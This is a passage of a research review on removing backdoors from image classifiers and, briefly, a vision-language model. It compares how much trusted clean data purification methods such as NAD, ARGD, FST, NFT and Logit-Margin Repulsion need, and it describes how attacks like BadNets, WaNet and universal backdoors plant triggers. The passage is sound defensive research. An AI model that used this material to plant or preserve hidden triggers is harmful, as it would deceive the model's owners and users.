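# How much trusted clean data backdoor removal needs, and where it can come from

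## What is the trusted clean data for?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network by tampering with its training. The network performs as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains the trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on deep networks in 2017 and have since published well over a hundred defences. Many of these defences, known as purification methods, try to remove the backdoor from a trained network without harming its other behaviour. Most purification methods need a small set of examples that the defender believes to be clean. Researchers call this the base set, the auxiliary dataset or the tuning set, and this report uses "trusted set" for all three.

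Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built what has become the standard example of a backdoored network. They took 8,612 training images for a classifier of U.S. traffic signs (stop signs, speed limits and warnings) and added copies of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed-limit signs. The resulting network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for one trained without the altered copies, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. An owner who tested this network only on clean photographs would find its accuracy less than one point below normal and have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

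The target class is the answer the attacker chose, here "speed limit". The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker tampered with. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of all examples, while Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, divide it by the number of clean examples. If 5,000 images in a set of 50,000 are poisoned, the rate is 10% by the first method and 11.1% by the second. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition that worked at a rate of only about 0.01%.

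Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target class. Evaluators leave out test images that belong to the target class, since a correct answer would otherwise count as a successful attack. A network without a backdoor still has an ASR slightly above zero because it misclassifies some images. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found an ASR of 0.6% to 4.5% on the nearly unpoisoned networks they accepted as controls. They count a backdoor as removed once the ASR is 5% or lower.

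Later attackers worked mostly on making the trigger harder to notice. Eight kinds recur in tests of purification:

- BadNets overwrites a few pixels at a fixed position, for example with a 3×3 white square.
- Blended mixes a whole second image, such as a picture of Hello Kitty, faintly into the original.
- SSBA (sample-specific backdoor attack) adds a barely perceptible pattern that differs from image to image.
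- WaNet warps the image slightly and adds no pattern at all.
- SIG adds a sinusoidal wave to images of the target class and leaves their labels alone.
- The label-consistent attack puts its trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.
- The low-frequency attack (LF) adds a smooth pattern across the whole image.
- The input-aware attack generates a separate small patch for each image, which does not work on any other.

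The label-consistent attack and SIG, which Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) introduced in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, are clean-label attacks, so someone checking the training set would find nothing mislabelled. Attackers using the other six methods normally relabel the images they tamper with. Papers disagree on whether the low-frequency trigger is the same for every image. Dunnett and colleagues list it as identical, whereas Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, group it with the sample-specific triggers.

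### The defender's position

The defender usually gets the network after someone else has trained it, perhaps a cloud provider or a stranger on a model-sharing site. In an industry survey that Dunnett and colleagues cite, 48.1% of respondents used third-party weights. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defence papers and found that nearly 60% of the defences act after training. The defender can read and change the weights, but does not know the trigger or the target class, has no triggered examples, and may not know whether there is a backdoor.

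The defender has a trusted set, but Wei and colleagues specify that it is too small to train a new network from scratch. The problem depends on this condition, because a defender with plenty of clean data could discard the suspect network and train another. The set may consist of vetted images from the original training data, new images of the same kind, or images from elsewhere. It may also be less clean than the defender believes.

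Papers give the size of the trusted set as a share of the original training set, called the clean budget. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. The usual budget of 5% is 2,500 of these images, or 250 per class if the set is drawn evenly. A budget of 1% is 500 images (50 per class), and 0.1% is 50 images (5 per class).

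The same percentage can mean very different numbers of images, though. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) estimates that 1% of ImageNet-6K, a web-scale image collection, is more than 78,000 images to inspect by hand. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so a "1% budget" in this literature usually means a few hundred small images.

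### Erasing the backdoor and keeping the accuracy

Guo and colleagues describe the defender's aim as "harmless removal", meaning that the ASR should fall close to zero and clean accuracy should stay about where it was. The defender needs the trusted set to help weaken the link from trigger to target class, and to keep the network good at its ordinary task as its weights change.

Training on clean examples preserves accuracy because it pushes the network towards correct answers. It is less obvious how these examples could weaken the link between the trigger and wrong answers, because none of them contains the trigger. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. Training adjusts each connection leading out of such a neuron in proportion to the neuron's activation, which is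 roughly zero on a clean image. Clean images therefore leave these connections almost unchanged, however often the defender repeats them. Weight decay, a slow shrinking of all weights that many training recipes include, still reduces them.

Gu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they retrained the final, fully connected layers of a backdoored U.S. network on clean Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A counterpart without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%, respectively. The backdoor neurons still fired, but this was a hard case for the defender because the convolutional layers, which contain those neurons, stayed frozen.

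Backdoor filters are not always clearly separate from the rest. Dunnett and colleagues point out that most filters respond to the trigger to some degree. Changing these shared filters to suit the clean task can therefore disturb the backdoor too, but often too little to remove it. Dunnett and colleagues report that work on FST and FT-SAM, two refinements of fine-tuning, began in both cases with the observation that plain fine-tuning was largely ineffective. In the FT-SAM work, the size of the weights barely changed under plain fine-tuning.

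### What each family of methods does with the set

Removal methods differ chiefly in where the push against the backdoor comes from, and this determines how they use the trusted set.

Vanilla fine-tuning continues ordinary training of all the weights on the trusted set, while linear probing retrains only the final classification layer. Both use the clean images as ordinary training data, and any harm to the backdoor is a by-product. Feature Shift Tuning (FST) gives the final layer new random weights, then minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty, λ(ω·ω̂), where ω is the new weight vector, ω̂ the old one and λ a constant that the defender picks. The penalty is large when the two vectors point the same way, so training turns the layer away from its backdoored state while a constraint keeps the length of ω fixed. FT-SAM trains the whole network. At each step it finds the small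 change to the weights that most increases the loss on the trusted set, then updates the weights so that the loss stays low even under that change.

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses the trusted set twice. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the network on the trusted images to get a teacher. Then the original network, the student, trains on the same images with an extra penalty whenever its attention maps (summaries of where a layer's activity concentrates) differ from the teacher's. The method depends on the teacher having lost the backdoor. Xu and colleagues had to discard their first teacher because fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 had left the backdoor intact, and they replaced it with one fine-tuned at 0.05.

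Pruning methods use the clean images to decide which parts of the network to remove. Fine-pruning measures how active each channel is on the trusted set and deletes the least active ones, because a channel that is idle on clean inputs may serve the backdoor. It then fine-tunes the network on the same images to repair the damage from pruning. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for small weight changes that most reduce accuracy on the trusted set. It learns a score between 0 and 1 for each neuron, chosen to keep accuracy high both with and without those changes, and removes the neurons with low scores.

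Methods that synthesise a trigger add it to the clean images. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign the clean images to that class. If one class needs an abnormally small patch, the method flags it as the likely target. The defender then trains the network on clean images with correct labels, half of them bearing the recovered patch. I-BAU also simulates a trigger on the clean images and trains the network to classify them correctly despite it. These methods give the defender, at least approximately, the correctly labelled triggered examples that the clean set lacked.

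### Why one number does not settle it

An experiment by Xu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 gives the clearest evidence that erasing a backdoor and keeping accuracy can need different amounts of data. They planted a BadNets trigger in ten separately trained networks at a 5% poisoning rate, then applied vanilla fine-tuning and fine-pruning with trusted sets of increasing size. The table shows the number of networks in which the ASR fell to 5% or lower and the average loss of clean accuracy. One fine-pruning run failed to complete at some sizes, so those results cover nine networks.

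| Trusted set | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: accuracy lost (points) | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-pruning: accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 images) | 0 of 10 | 0.59 | 9 of 10 | 3.80 |
| 5% (2,500) | 1 of 10 | 1.16 | 9 of 9 | 2.27 |
| 10% (5,000) | 1 of 10 | 1.04 | 9 of 9 | 1.62 |
| 20% (10,000) | 6 of 10 | 0.69 | 10 of 10 | 1.04 |
| 100% (50,000) | 10 of 10 | −0.40 (a gain) | 9 of 9 | −0.05 (a gain) |

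With fine-tuning, 500 images were plenty for preserving accuracy but useless for erasing the backdoor. With fine-pruning, 500 images were enough to identify the channels to cut in nine networks out of ten, and any further images served to repair the damage from pruning. Xu and colleagues also fine-pruned networks that had never been poisoned. With 500 images, these lost 3.79 points of accuracy, practically the same as the backdoored ones. The loss at that size therefore had almost nothing to do with the backdoor and came from pruning with only 500 images for repairs.

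These counts are not general thresholds. Every row used the same number of passes over the data, so a larger trusted set also meant more training steps, and Xu and colleagues attribute the change in accuracy loss to the steps rather than the data. The settings matter at least as much. With 2,500 images and a learning rate of 0.05 instead of the table's 0.02, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all eight networks they tried, but lowered accuracy by 4.28 points. Fine-tuning removed a BadNets backdoor all 11 times they ran it in BackdoorBench, a widely used testing toolkit, but only one time in eight when they used the toolkit's settings in their own set-up.

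More aggressive removal can also damage the network. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a case in which clean fine-tuning of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, reduced the ASR of a Blended trigger to 0.20%. The model's score on its normal task also fell from 83.56 to 8.66, a loss that ASR alone would not show.

Detecting a backdoor takes far less data than either job. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), ten clean images per class gave a detection accuracy above 80% for networks trained on 5,000 images per class.

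The kind of data also matters, and data that works well for removing a backdoor may not work as well for preserving accuracy. Wei and colleagues purified CIFAR-10 networks with trusted sets of equal size from different sources. Against BadNets, fine-tuning on held-out CIFAR-10 images left 88.72% clean accuracy and an ASR of 1.90%. Similar-looking ImageNet images gave about the same ASR, 1.67%, but only 76.42% accuracy. Images from the network's own training set preserved accuracy best, but fine-tuning on them struggled to remove the Blended backdoor, and unfamiliar images removed it better. Wei and colleagues think this is probably because unfamiliar data moves the weights further from their backdoored starting point. The same movement can also make the network lose some of what it learned about its ordinary task.

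## How little clean data has been enough on small image benchmarks?

The 5% budget common in purification tests is a convention, not a minimum found by shrinking the trusted set until removal failed. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested every method with the same 5% of the clean training data and did not justify the figure. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) kept 5% as its default, citing the earlier paper as precedent. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) followed other earlier work and used 2% each of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

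The usual clean set has since become smaller. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, set aside 1% for their method, Neural mask Fine-Tuning (NFT). Yang, Xu and colleagues (CVPR 2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, also used 1%, but they took it from the test images, and CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 of those.

The table below gives results at clean-data budgets the researchers fixed in advance. Arrows go from the backdoored network's result to the purified network's, and each figure is an average over several attacks. ResNet-18 and PreActResNet-18 are standard 18-layer image classifiers, while WRN-16-1 is a much narrower 16-layer one.

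| Method | Dataset and network | Poisoning rate | Trusted images | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD, Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 (GTSRB for one attack), WRN-16-1 | 5–10% | 2,500 (5%) | 99.04 → 7.22 | 83.50 → 80.83 |
| FST, Min and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.3–5% | 1,000 (2%) | 87.81 → 0.52 | 94.06 → 93.07 |
| FST, Min and colleagues | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.15–5% | about 780 (2%) | 82.13 → 0.41 | 97.40 → 96.17 |
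| NFT, Karim and colleagues | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 10% | 500 (1%) | 99.3 → 3.6 | 91.7 → 89.8 |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion, Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10% | 100 (1% of the test set) | 98.1 → 0.5 | 95.8 → 95.2 |

The NFT row is an average over 14 attacks, and the Logit-Margin Repulsion row is an average over seven. A result from a single set size shows that a method worked with that many images, but not whether fewer would have been enough. Finding that out requires testing different numbers of images. The next table lists four papers that report such tests on CIFAR-10, with the outcome at the smallest set tried in each.

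| Method | Network | Poisoning rate | Range of trusted images | ASR at the smallest (%) | Clean accuracy at the smallest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD, Li and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | 5–10% | 500–10,000 | 99.04 → 35.93 | 83.50 → 78.81 |
| ARGD, Xia and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | 20% (8% for one attack) | 500–10,000 | 87.53 → 3.58 | 81.66 → 76.57 |
| FST, Min and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 5% or less | 50–1,000 | under 2 afterwards | shown as a curve |
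| NFT against WaNet, Karim and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | 10% | 10–500 | 98.64 → 5.85 | 92.29 → 82.46 |

### Neural Attention Distillation, the source of the 5%

NAD borrows from model compression, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In NAD both start as the same backdoored network, and the procedure has four steps:

1. The teacher trains on the trusted images for ten passes, and its weights stay fixed from then on.
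2. The defender feeds each trusted image to both networks. After each of the three groups of layers in WRN-16-1, a network holds a stack of activation grids F₁, F₂ and so on, one per channel. NAD squares every value and adds up the stack, A(F) = Σᵢ|Fᵢ|². This leaves a single grid, the attention map, which is brightest where the layer responds most.
3. NAD scales each attention map to unit length and measures the distance between the student's map and the teacher's at each of the three points.
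4. The student trains for ten passes on the usual classification loss plus β times the sum of those distances. The constant β sets how closely the student must follow the teacher.

Clean images barely activate the backdoor neurons, so plain fine-tuning often leaves those neurons largely unchanged. Li and colleagues argue that NAD still gives them some correction because its attention maps mix silent and active channels. This argument is mathematically doubtful, because the correction that passes through a squared activation is proportional to the activation itself, so a nearly silent channel receives almost none. Their experiment is more persuasive. When they aligned the raw activations channel by channel, a BadNets backdoor kept an ASR of 98.44%, but when they aligned the attention maps, the ASR fell to 3.81%.

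With 2,500 clean images, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks to 7.22% and lowered accuracy by about 2.7 points. Vanilla fine-tuning on the same images left an ASR of 37.36%, and fine-pruning left 67.00%. NAD was weakest against the Trojan attack, which derives its trigger from the network itself, with an ASR of 19.63%.

Li and colleagues then varied the trusted set from 1% to 20% of the training data. With 1% (500 images), NAD left an ASR of 35.93%. With 20% (10,000 images), it brought the ASR close to zero, while vanilla fine-tuning ended about ten points higher. NAD's ASR was still falling at 5% (2,500 images), and getting it near zero took several times more data. Fine-pruning barely improved with more than 2,500 images, although 500 had usually been enough for it in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. Li and colleagues think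 that backdoor and ordinary functions share the few channels in the last convolutional layer of the narrow WRN-16-1, which leaves little that is safe to prune.

The 5% figure also does not account for the clean data needed to tune the method. Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, which a defender who does not know the attack cannot do. They suggest that defenders instead raise β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level. They also found that the student starts to copy the teacher's remaining faults if training runs for 20 passes, and they recommend stopping once accuracy on validation images no longer improves, at about the fifth pass. Both recommendations require clean images that the network is not training on. A defender with 2,500 images can set aside a few hundred for this, but one with 50 cannot hold back many without substantially shrinking the training set.

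### The budget test with ARGD

Xia and colleagues extended NAD in Attention Relation Graph Distillation (ARGD). NAD compares the student's attention map with the teacher's only at the same depth. ARGD also compares how the maps at different depths relate. It treats each network's three maps as the nodes of a graph and the distance between each pair as an edge. ARGD penalizes differences between the student's and teacher's nodes, as NAD does, and between their edges. A third penalty uses learned weights to determine which of the teacher's maps each student map should resemble most.

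At the 5% budget, they added these parts one by one. Vanilla fine-tuning gave an average ASR of 6.29%. Adding the node penalty lowered it to 5.70%, then the edge penalty to 3.03% and the third penalty to 2.41%. Clean accuracy stayed between 79.04% and 80.38%.

They also tested four methods, each with four sizes of trusted set, against BadNets, Trojan, Blended, SIG, the label-consistent attack and Refool, which uses a natural-looking reflection as its trigger. Mode connectivity repair (MCR) trains a path of intermediate networks between two endpoints and keeps one network from along the path. Each cell gives the average attack success rate (ASR) followed by the average clean accuracy, both in per cent. The backdoored networks started at an ASR of 87.53% and an accuracy of 81.66%.

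| Method | 500 images (1%) | 2,500 (5%) | 5,000 (10%) | 10,000 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 7.78 / 76.04 | 6.29 / 79.31 | 6.66 / 80.75 | 4.38 / 82.17 |
| MCR | 41.34 / 79.88 | 17.49 / 79.10 | 14.21 / 80.29 | 7.01 / 82.06 |
| NAD | 6.38 / 64.06 | 5.70 / 79.04 | 5.18 / 80.69 | 3.91 / 82.31 |
| ARGD | 3.58 / 76.57 | 2.41 / 80.38 | 3.01 / 81.21 | 2.64 / 82.52 |

For three of the four methods, ASR hardly depends on the number of clean images. Twenty times more images lowered it by 3.4 points for fine-tuning, 2.5 for NAD and less than one for ARGD. ARGD did slightly worse with 5,000 images than with 2,500, which suggests that differences of half a point are noise. The extra images mostly improved accuracy. NAD's accuracy rose 15 points between 500 and 2,500 images, while its ASR changed by less than one. MCR showed the opposite pattern, keeping its accuracy with 500 images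 but leaving a backdoor that still worked on four out of ten triggered images.

Xia and colleagues emphasise that ARGD reached a lower attack success rate with 500 clean images than any other method did with 10,000. But it beat NAD by only a third of a point (3.58% against 3.91%), and its accuracy with 500 images was nearly six points below NAD's with 10,000. With the smallest clean set, ARGD's accuracy was only half a point higher than that of vanilla fine-tuning.

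The starting networks were also weak. Their clean accuracy was about 82%, some 12 points below that of the ResNet-18 networks that Min and colleagues purified. Two of the six backdoors were poorly planted, with a starting ASR of 45.94% for the label-consistent attack and 79.42% for Blended. Every method raised clean accuracy when given 10,000 images, so these networks could still learn from a fifth of their own training data. A network that starts at 94% has less room to improve and can lose more accuracy.

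Vanilla fine-tuning left an ASR of 6.29% in Xia and colleagues' experiments, compared with 37.36% in the original NAD experiments by Li and colleagues, although both used the same budget (5%), network and starting learning rate. At least two differences could explain the gap. Xia and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data for most attacks, while Li and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10%, and backdoors from heavier poisoning are often easier to remove. Xia and colleagues also fine-tuned the network for ten more passes over the trusted images after the first ten. Whether 5% was enough therefore depended on more than the number of images.

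### Why accuracy can fail before the attack does

Fine-tuning on a small set overfits. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so it can fit 500 images almost perfectly in many ways, most of which do worse than the original weights on other images. The loss on the trusted images falls while the number of errors on new images rises. The full training set ruled out these worse solutions, but 1% of it is too little data to do so. Li and colleagues trained a WRN-16-1 from scratch on 2,500 images, and it reached a clean accuracy of 61.21%, against 85.65% for the backdoored network trained on the full set.

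Removing a backdoor takes less clean data than restoring clean accuracy. The ASR falls whenever triggered images stop landing in the target class, wherever they land instead, so a large enough change to the weights can lower it even if the network learns nothing. With NAD against BadNets, one pass at the high initial learning rate brought the ASR down to 1.36% but also cut clean accuracy to 47.25%. After five passes, accuracy had recovered to 81.55% and the ASR had risen to 4.21%. The first pass erased the backdoor, and the other four restored much of the accuracy using 2,500 images. With 500 images, the network can lose just as much accuracy but recovers less of it.

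Too little clean data does not always hurt accuracy first. Two groups ran NAD with 500 images on the same kind of network and got opposite failures. Xia and colleagues reduced ASR to 6.38% but lost 17.6 points of accuracy, while Li and colleagues lost only 4.69 points but left ASR at 35.93%. NAD has a parameter, β, that trades accuracy against ASR, and the two results look like different positions on that trade-off, although the difference in poisoning rates also plays a part. When the clean budget is too small, the defender must accept either a large loss of accuracy or a high ASR, depending on how aggressively they try to remove the backdoor.

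### Tuning masks instead of weights

One way to reduce overfitting is to give the network less freedom to change. In NFT, Karim and colleagues freeze all the weights and train only a mask for each neuron or convolutional filter, a single number that starts at 1 and multiplies all the weights leading into it. A ResNet-18 has some 4,000 convolutional filters, so NFT fits only a few thousand values to the trusted images, while ordinary fine-tuning fits 11 million. Training can weaken a filter but cannot give it a new function, so the network keeps the features it learned from its full training set.

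Two further constraints keep the masks close to their starting values. First, each mask has a lower limit that depends on its depth in the network. The best limit Karim and colleagues found was 0.8·e^(−0.5l) for layer l, so a filter in the first layer keeps at least about half its strength, while training can switch off a filter in the tenth layer almost completely. Second, they penalize the total change in the masks, with a coefficient of 0.0005 divided by the number of trusted images per class. This makes the penalty fifty times stronger with one image per class than with fifty, since having fewer images increases the risk of overfitting.

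To remove the backdoor, Karim and colleagues train the masks on images blended with MixUp, which averages two clean images and their labels in the same random proportions. They prove that the loss on these blends is an upper bound on the network's loss on triggered images with correct labels, so reducing the first should reduce the second. The proof covers a simplified two-class network and triggers below a certain size. It also assumes that the network reacts no more strongly to the trigger than to the clean image, which is not true of a backdoored network before this training.

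Tests in the NFT paper suggest that MixUp matters less than the paper's proof implies. With ten clean images and no MixUp, NFT still reduced the attack success rate on three attacks from about 99% or 100% to 10–12%. Adding MixUp lowered it by roughly another six percentage points. Most of the removal therefore came from tuning masks on clean images.

### From fifty images down to ten

Min and colleagues tested FST, which pushes the final layer away from its backdoored weights, using between 2% and 0.1% of CIFAR-10 as clean data. With 0.1% (50 images, or five per class), the overall attack success rate was still below 2%. This is striking because they worked mainly at low poisoning rates, where plain fine-tuning often fails. They credit the constraint that fixes the length of the final layer's weights, which narrows the range of possible solutions.

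Two things limit what a defender can conclude from this experiment. Min and colleagues state an ASR for the 50-image set but show clean accuracy, which small sets usually damage, only as a curve. The smaller set may also have meant less training. With the batch size of 128 and the ten passes that they used elsewhere on CIFAR-10, 50 images give ten weight updates, compared with 80 for 1,000 images. Unless they changed the schedule, the experiment varied the number of images and the amount of training together, as did the budget test by Xu and colleagues.

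Karim and colleagues tested clean sets as small as ten images, one per class, and reported accuracy at each size. The table shows NFT's results against WaNet and LIRA, two attacks with barely visible triggers. In LIRA, the attacker trains a generator to produce the trigger.

| Trusted images | WaNet: ASR (%) | WaNet: accuracy (%) | LIRA: ASR (%) | LIRA: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (backdoored network) | 98.64 | 92.29 | 99.25 | 92.15 |
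| 10 | 5.85 | 82.46 | 6.48 | 81.94 |
| 100 | 4.64 | 88.02 | 4.33 | 88.75 |
| 500 | 2.38 | 89.65 | 1.53 | 90.57 |

Ten images cut ASR by more than 90 points on both attacks, and using 500 cut it by only three to five points more. The extra images did more to preserve accuracy, which fell by about ten points with ten images, three to four with 100, and about two or three with 500. Against a third, input-aware attack, ten images gave an ASR of 5.11% and an accuracy of 80.32%. With ten images, all three ASRs were just above the 5% that Xu and colleagues count as removal, so one image per class narrowly missed their threshold.

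Accuracy was about seven points lower without the penalty on changes to the masks. Karim and colleagues also plotted how the network groups images internally after training on one image per class. Without the penalty, the separate cluster of triggered images had broken up, but the clusters of ordinary classes had moved closer together. With the penalty, the gaps between the ordinary classes were larger. The backdoor was gone in both cases, so the penalty only protected accuracy.

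Before NFT, Chai and Chen targeted sets this small with adversarial weight masking (AWM), which they proposed in 2022 for what they called one-shot erasing. Like NFT, AWM learns masks, but it also searches for input changes that mislead the network and could stand in for the unknown trigger. Karim and colleagues compared AWM with NFT. With 100 images against the input-aware attack, AWM cut the ASR from 100% to 9.16% but also lowered accuracy from 92.52% to 85.33%. With 500 images, AWM lost an average of 3.71 points of accuracy across 14 attacks, while NFT lost 1.81.

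With ten images, NFT again did better than AWM. Karim and colleagues attribute this to AWM's search, which finds a poor substitute for the trigger when it has so few images. They add that AWM's penalty favours masks close to zero, which helps to remove the backdoor but lowers accuracy. Karim and colleagues developed NFT and chose the settings for AWM, so their results are weak evidence against Chai and Chen's claims. The results do show that a method designed for one image per class can perform quite differently when other researchers test it.

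Even 500 images were not enough to remove every attack. The composite attack's trigger mixes ordinary features from existing classes, so there is no foreign pattern to remove. At a 1% budget, NFT left the attack's ASR at 21.60%. The best of the five competitors in that comparison, a pruning method called RNP, left 17.72%, and I-BAU left 45.11%. NFT's 3.6% average in the first table includes this failure.

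### Logit-Margin Repulsion and the 0.1% claim

Yang and colleagues claim that their method works with 0.1% clean data or even less. It also handles a newer threat, backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the network to run on smaller hardware. The method works on the logits, the raw scores a network gives each class before picking the highest. A trigger succeeds by raising the target class's logit above all others, so the defender can try to keep that logit so low on clean images that the trigger can no longer raise it above the rest.

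The defender must first find the target class. Yang and colleagues do this by briefly training the network to misclassify a small batch of clean images. This suppresses the ordinary neurons and leaves the backdoor neurons largely intact, so they suspect the class with the highest average log-probability afterwards. They report that this method identified the right class in every test.

Purification then has two phases. In the first, the network trains on the clean images with a penalty whenever the suspect class's logit comes within 3 of the highest competing logit on an image that does not belong to the suspect class. The ordinary classification loss ignores images of the suspect class to avoid strengthening the backdoor, and a weaker penalty keeps the other classes apart. In the second phase, the defender compares the final layer's weights before and after the first phase and cuts off the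 inputs whose weights to the suspect class changed most, since these probably carried the backdoor. A short round of normal fine-tuning then restores accuracy on the suspect class.

On CIFAR-10, purification reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to between 0.17% and 0.93% on seven attacks, with accuracy between 94.45% and 95.85%. With the same clean images, NAD left an ASR of 91.73% on one of the seven, DFST, which hides its trigger in the network's internal features, and reduced accuracy to 66.27%. Against BadNets, NAD reached an ASR of 1.44% and an accuracy of 95.98%. By contrast, Xia and colleagues found that NAD lost 17.6 points of accuracy on average with 500 images. Budgets that suit a narrow, weakly trained network evidently do not carry over to a ResNet-18, even with the same dataset and method.

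The way Yang and colleagues planted the backdoors may have helped. They injected them into networks that already had high accuracy, so the networks had learned good features for the ordinary task before they were trained on any poisoned data. For WaNet, the purified network was more accurate than the backdoored one (95.50% against 93.10%), which would make sense if fine-tuning recovered something that the injection had disturbed.

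The percentages also leave the size of the trusted set unclear. Yang and colleagues describe a defender who holds about 1% of the training set, which would be 500 CIFAR-10 images, but in their experiments they sampled 1% of the test set, which is 100 images. The claim of 0.1% could therefore mean 50 images or 10, depending on whether it refers to the training set or the test set.

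## Does the need grow with the dataset, the number of classes and the kind of model?

A defender with a larger dataset than CIFAR-10 has to decide whether to keep constant the share of the training set, the total number of clean images, or the number of images per class. These three are indistinguishable on CIFAR-10 alone because they change in proportion, but that relationship does not hold across datasets. For example, 5% of the training set is 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, 1% is 12,800 images, compared with 500 on CIFAR-10, but only about 13 per class instead of 50.

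*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) tested a method called FIP on the four datasets in the table below, using a different share of clean data on most of them. The group used the same shares in its work on NFT, which tunes one mask per filter. The last two columns give FIP's average results over 9 to 14 attacks per dataset.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean share | Clean images | Clean images per class | Fall in ASR (points) | Accuracy lost (points) |
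|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1% | 500 | 50 | 95.86 | 2.28 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 3% | about 1,180 | 27 | 97.51 | 1.47 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 5% | 5,000 | 25 | 96.10 | 3.08 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 3% | about 38,400 | 38 | 95.44 | 2.40 |

Across these datasets, the total number of clean images varies by a factor of 77 and the share by a factor of five, but the number per class varies only by a factor of two. Karim and colleagues raised the share on GTSRB because it has fewer images per class, and on Tiny-ImageNet because a smaller set seemed to hurt clean accuracy. They chose these budgets by judgement and did not publish a full comparison for each dataset, so smaller budgets might also have worked.

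The number of clean images per class plausibly matters because the network has to keep telling all the classes apart. A clean photograph of a cat helps it keep recognising cats but does little for fire engines.

### One image per class, from 43 classes to 1,000

In the supplement to the NFT paper, Karim and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the method exactly one clean image per class on three datasets. They used the Trojan attack and ISSBA, an attack with invisible, sample-specific triggers. All six backdoors had an ASR above 98% before removal.

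| Dataset | Clean images | Share of training set | Trojan: ASR left (%) | Trojan: accuracy lost (points) | ISSBA: ASR left (%) | ISSBA: accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 43 | 0.11% | 7.31 | 9.80 | 6.53 | 12.98 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.20% | 11.26 | 10.69 | 13.93 | 13.54 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 0.08% | 14.65 | 11.18 | 17.43 | 13.35 |

The loss of accuracy barely changed although the number of classes rose 23-fold, and it was close to the ten points or so that NFT lost on CIFAR-10 with one image per class. Neither the total number of images nor the share of the training set predicts accuracy as well as the number of images per class. With 1,000 images in total, NFT lost 11 to 13 points on ImageNet-1K, but with 500 it lost an average of 1.81 points on CIFAR-10. With 0.2% of the training set, it lost 11 to 14 points on Tiny-ImageNet but only three to four on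 CIFAR-10, where 0.2% is ten images per class.

Each point of accuracy lost is a larger share of a network's correct answers on a harder dataset, though. Against the Trojan attack, the Tiny-ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 59.16% to 48.47%, so it lost almost a fifth of its correct answers, while the GTSRB network lost about a tenth.

The ASR rose with the number of classes, roughly doubling between GTSRB and ImageNet-1K. The same happened with FT-SAM, which left an ASR of 17.45% on GTSRB and 41.83% on ImageNet-1K against the Trojan attack. So one image per class does not remove backdoors equally well on every dataset. But the number of classes may not be the cause, because the networks also became deeper from one dataset to the next and the poisoning rate varied.

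More images improved both backdoor removal and accuracy. With 3% of ImageNet-1K, or about 38 images per class, NFT reduced the Trojan attack success rate (ASR) to 3.16% and lost 1.65 points of accuracy.

### The attack that took 40% of ImageNet to remove

The most pessimistic figure for a large dataset comes from *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, by Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum. Instead of a single target class, their backdoor lets the attacker send any image to any of the 1,000 classes by choosing among 1,000 triggers. Attacks on a single class usually need hundreds of poisoned images, so covering every class separately would mean poisoning more than 10% of the dataset. Schneider and his co-authors managed with as few as two images per class by giving similar classes similar triggers:

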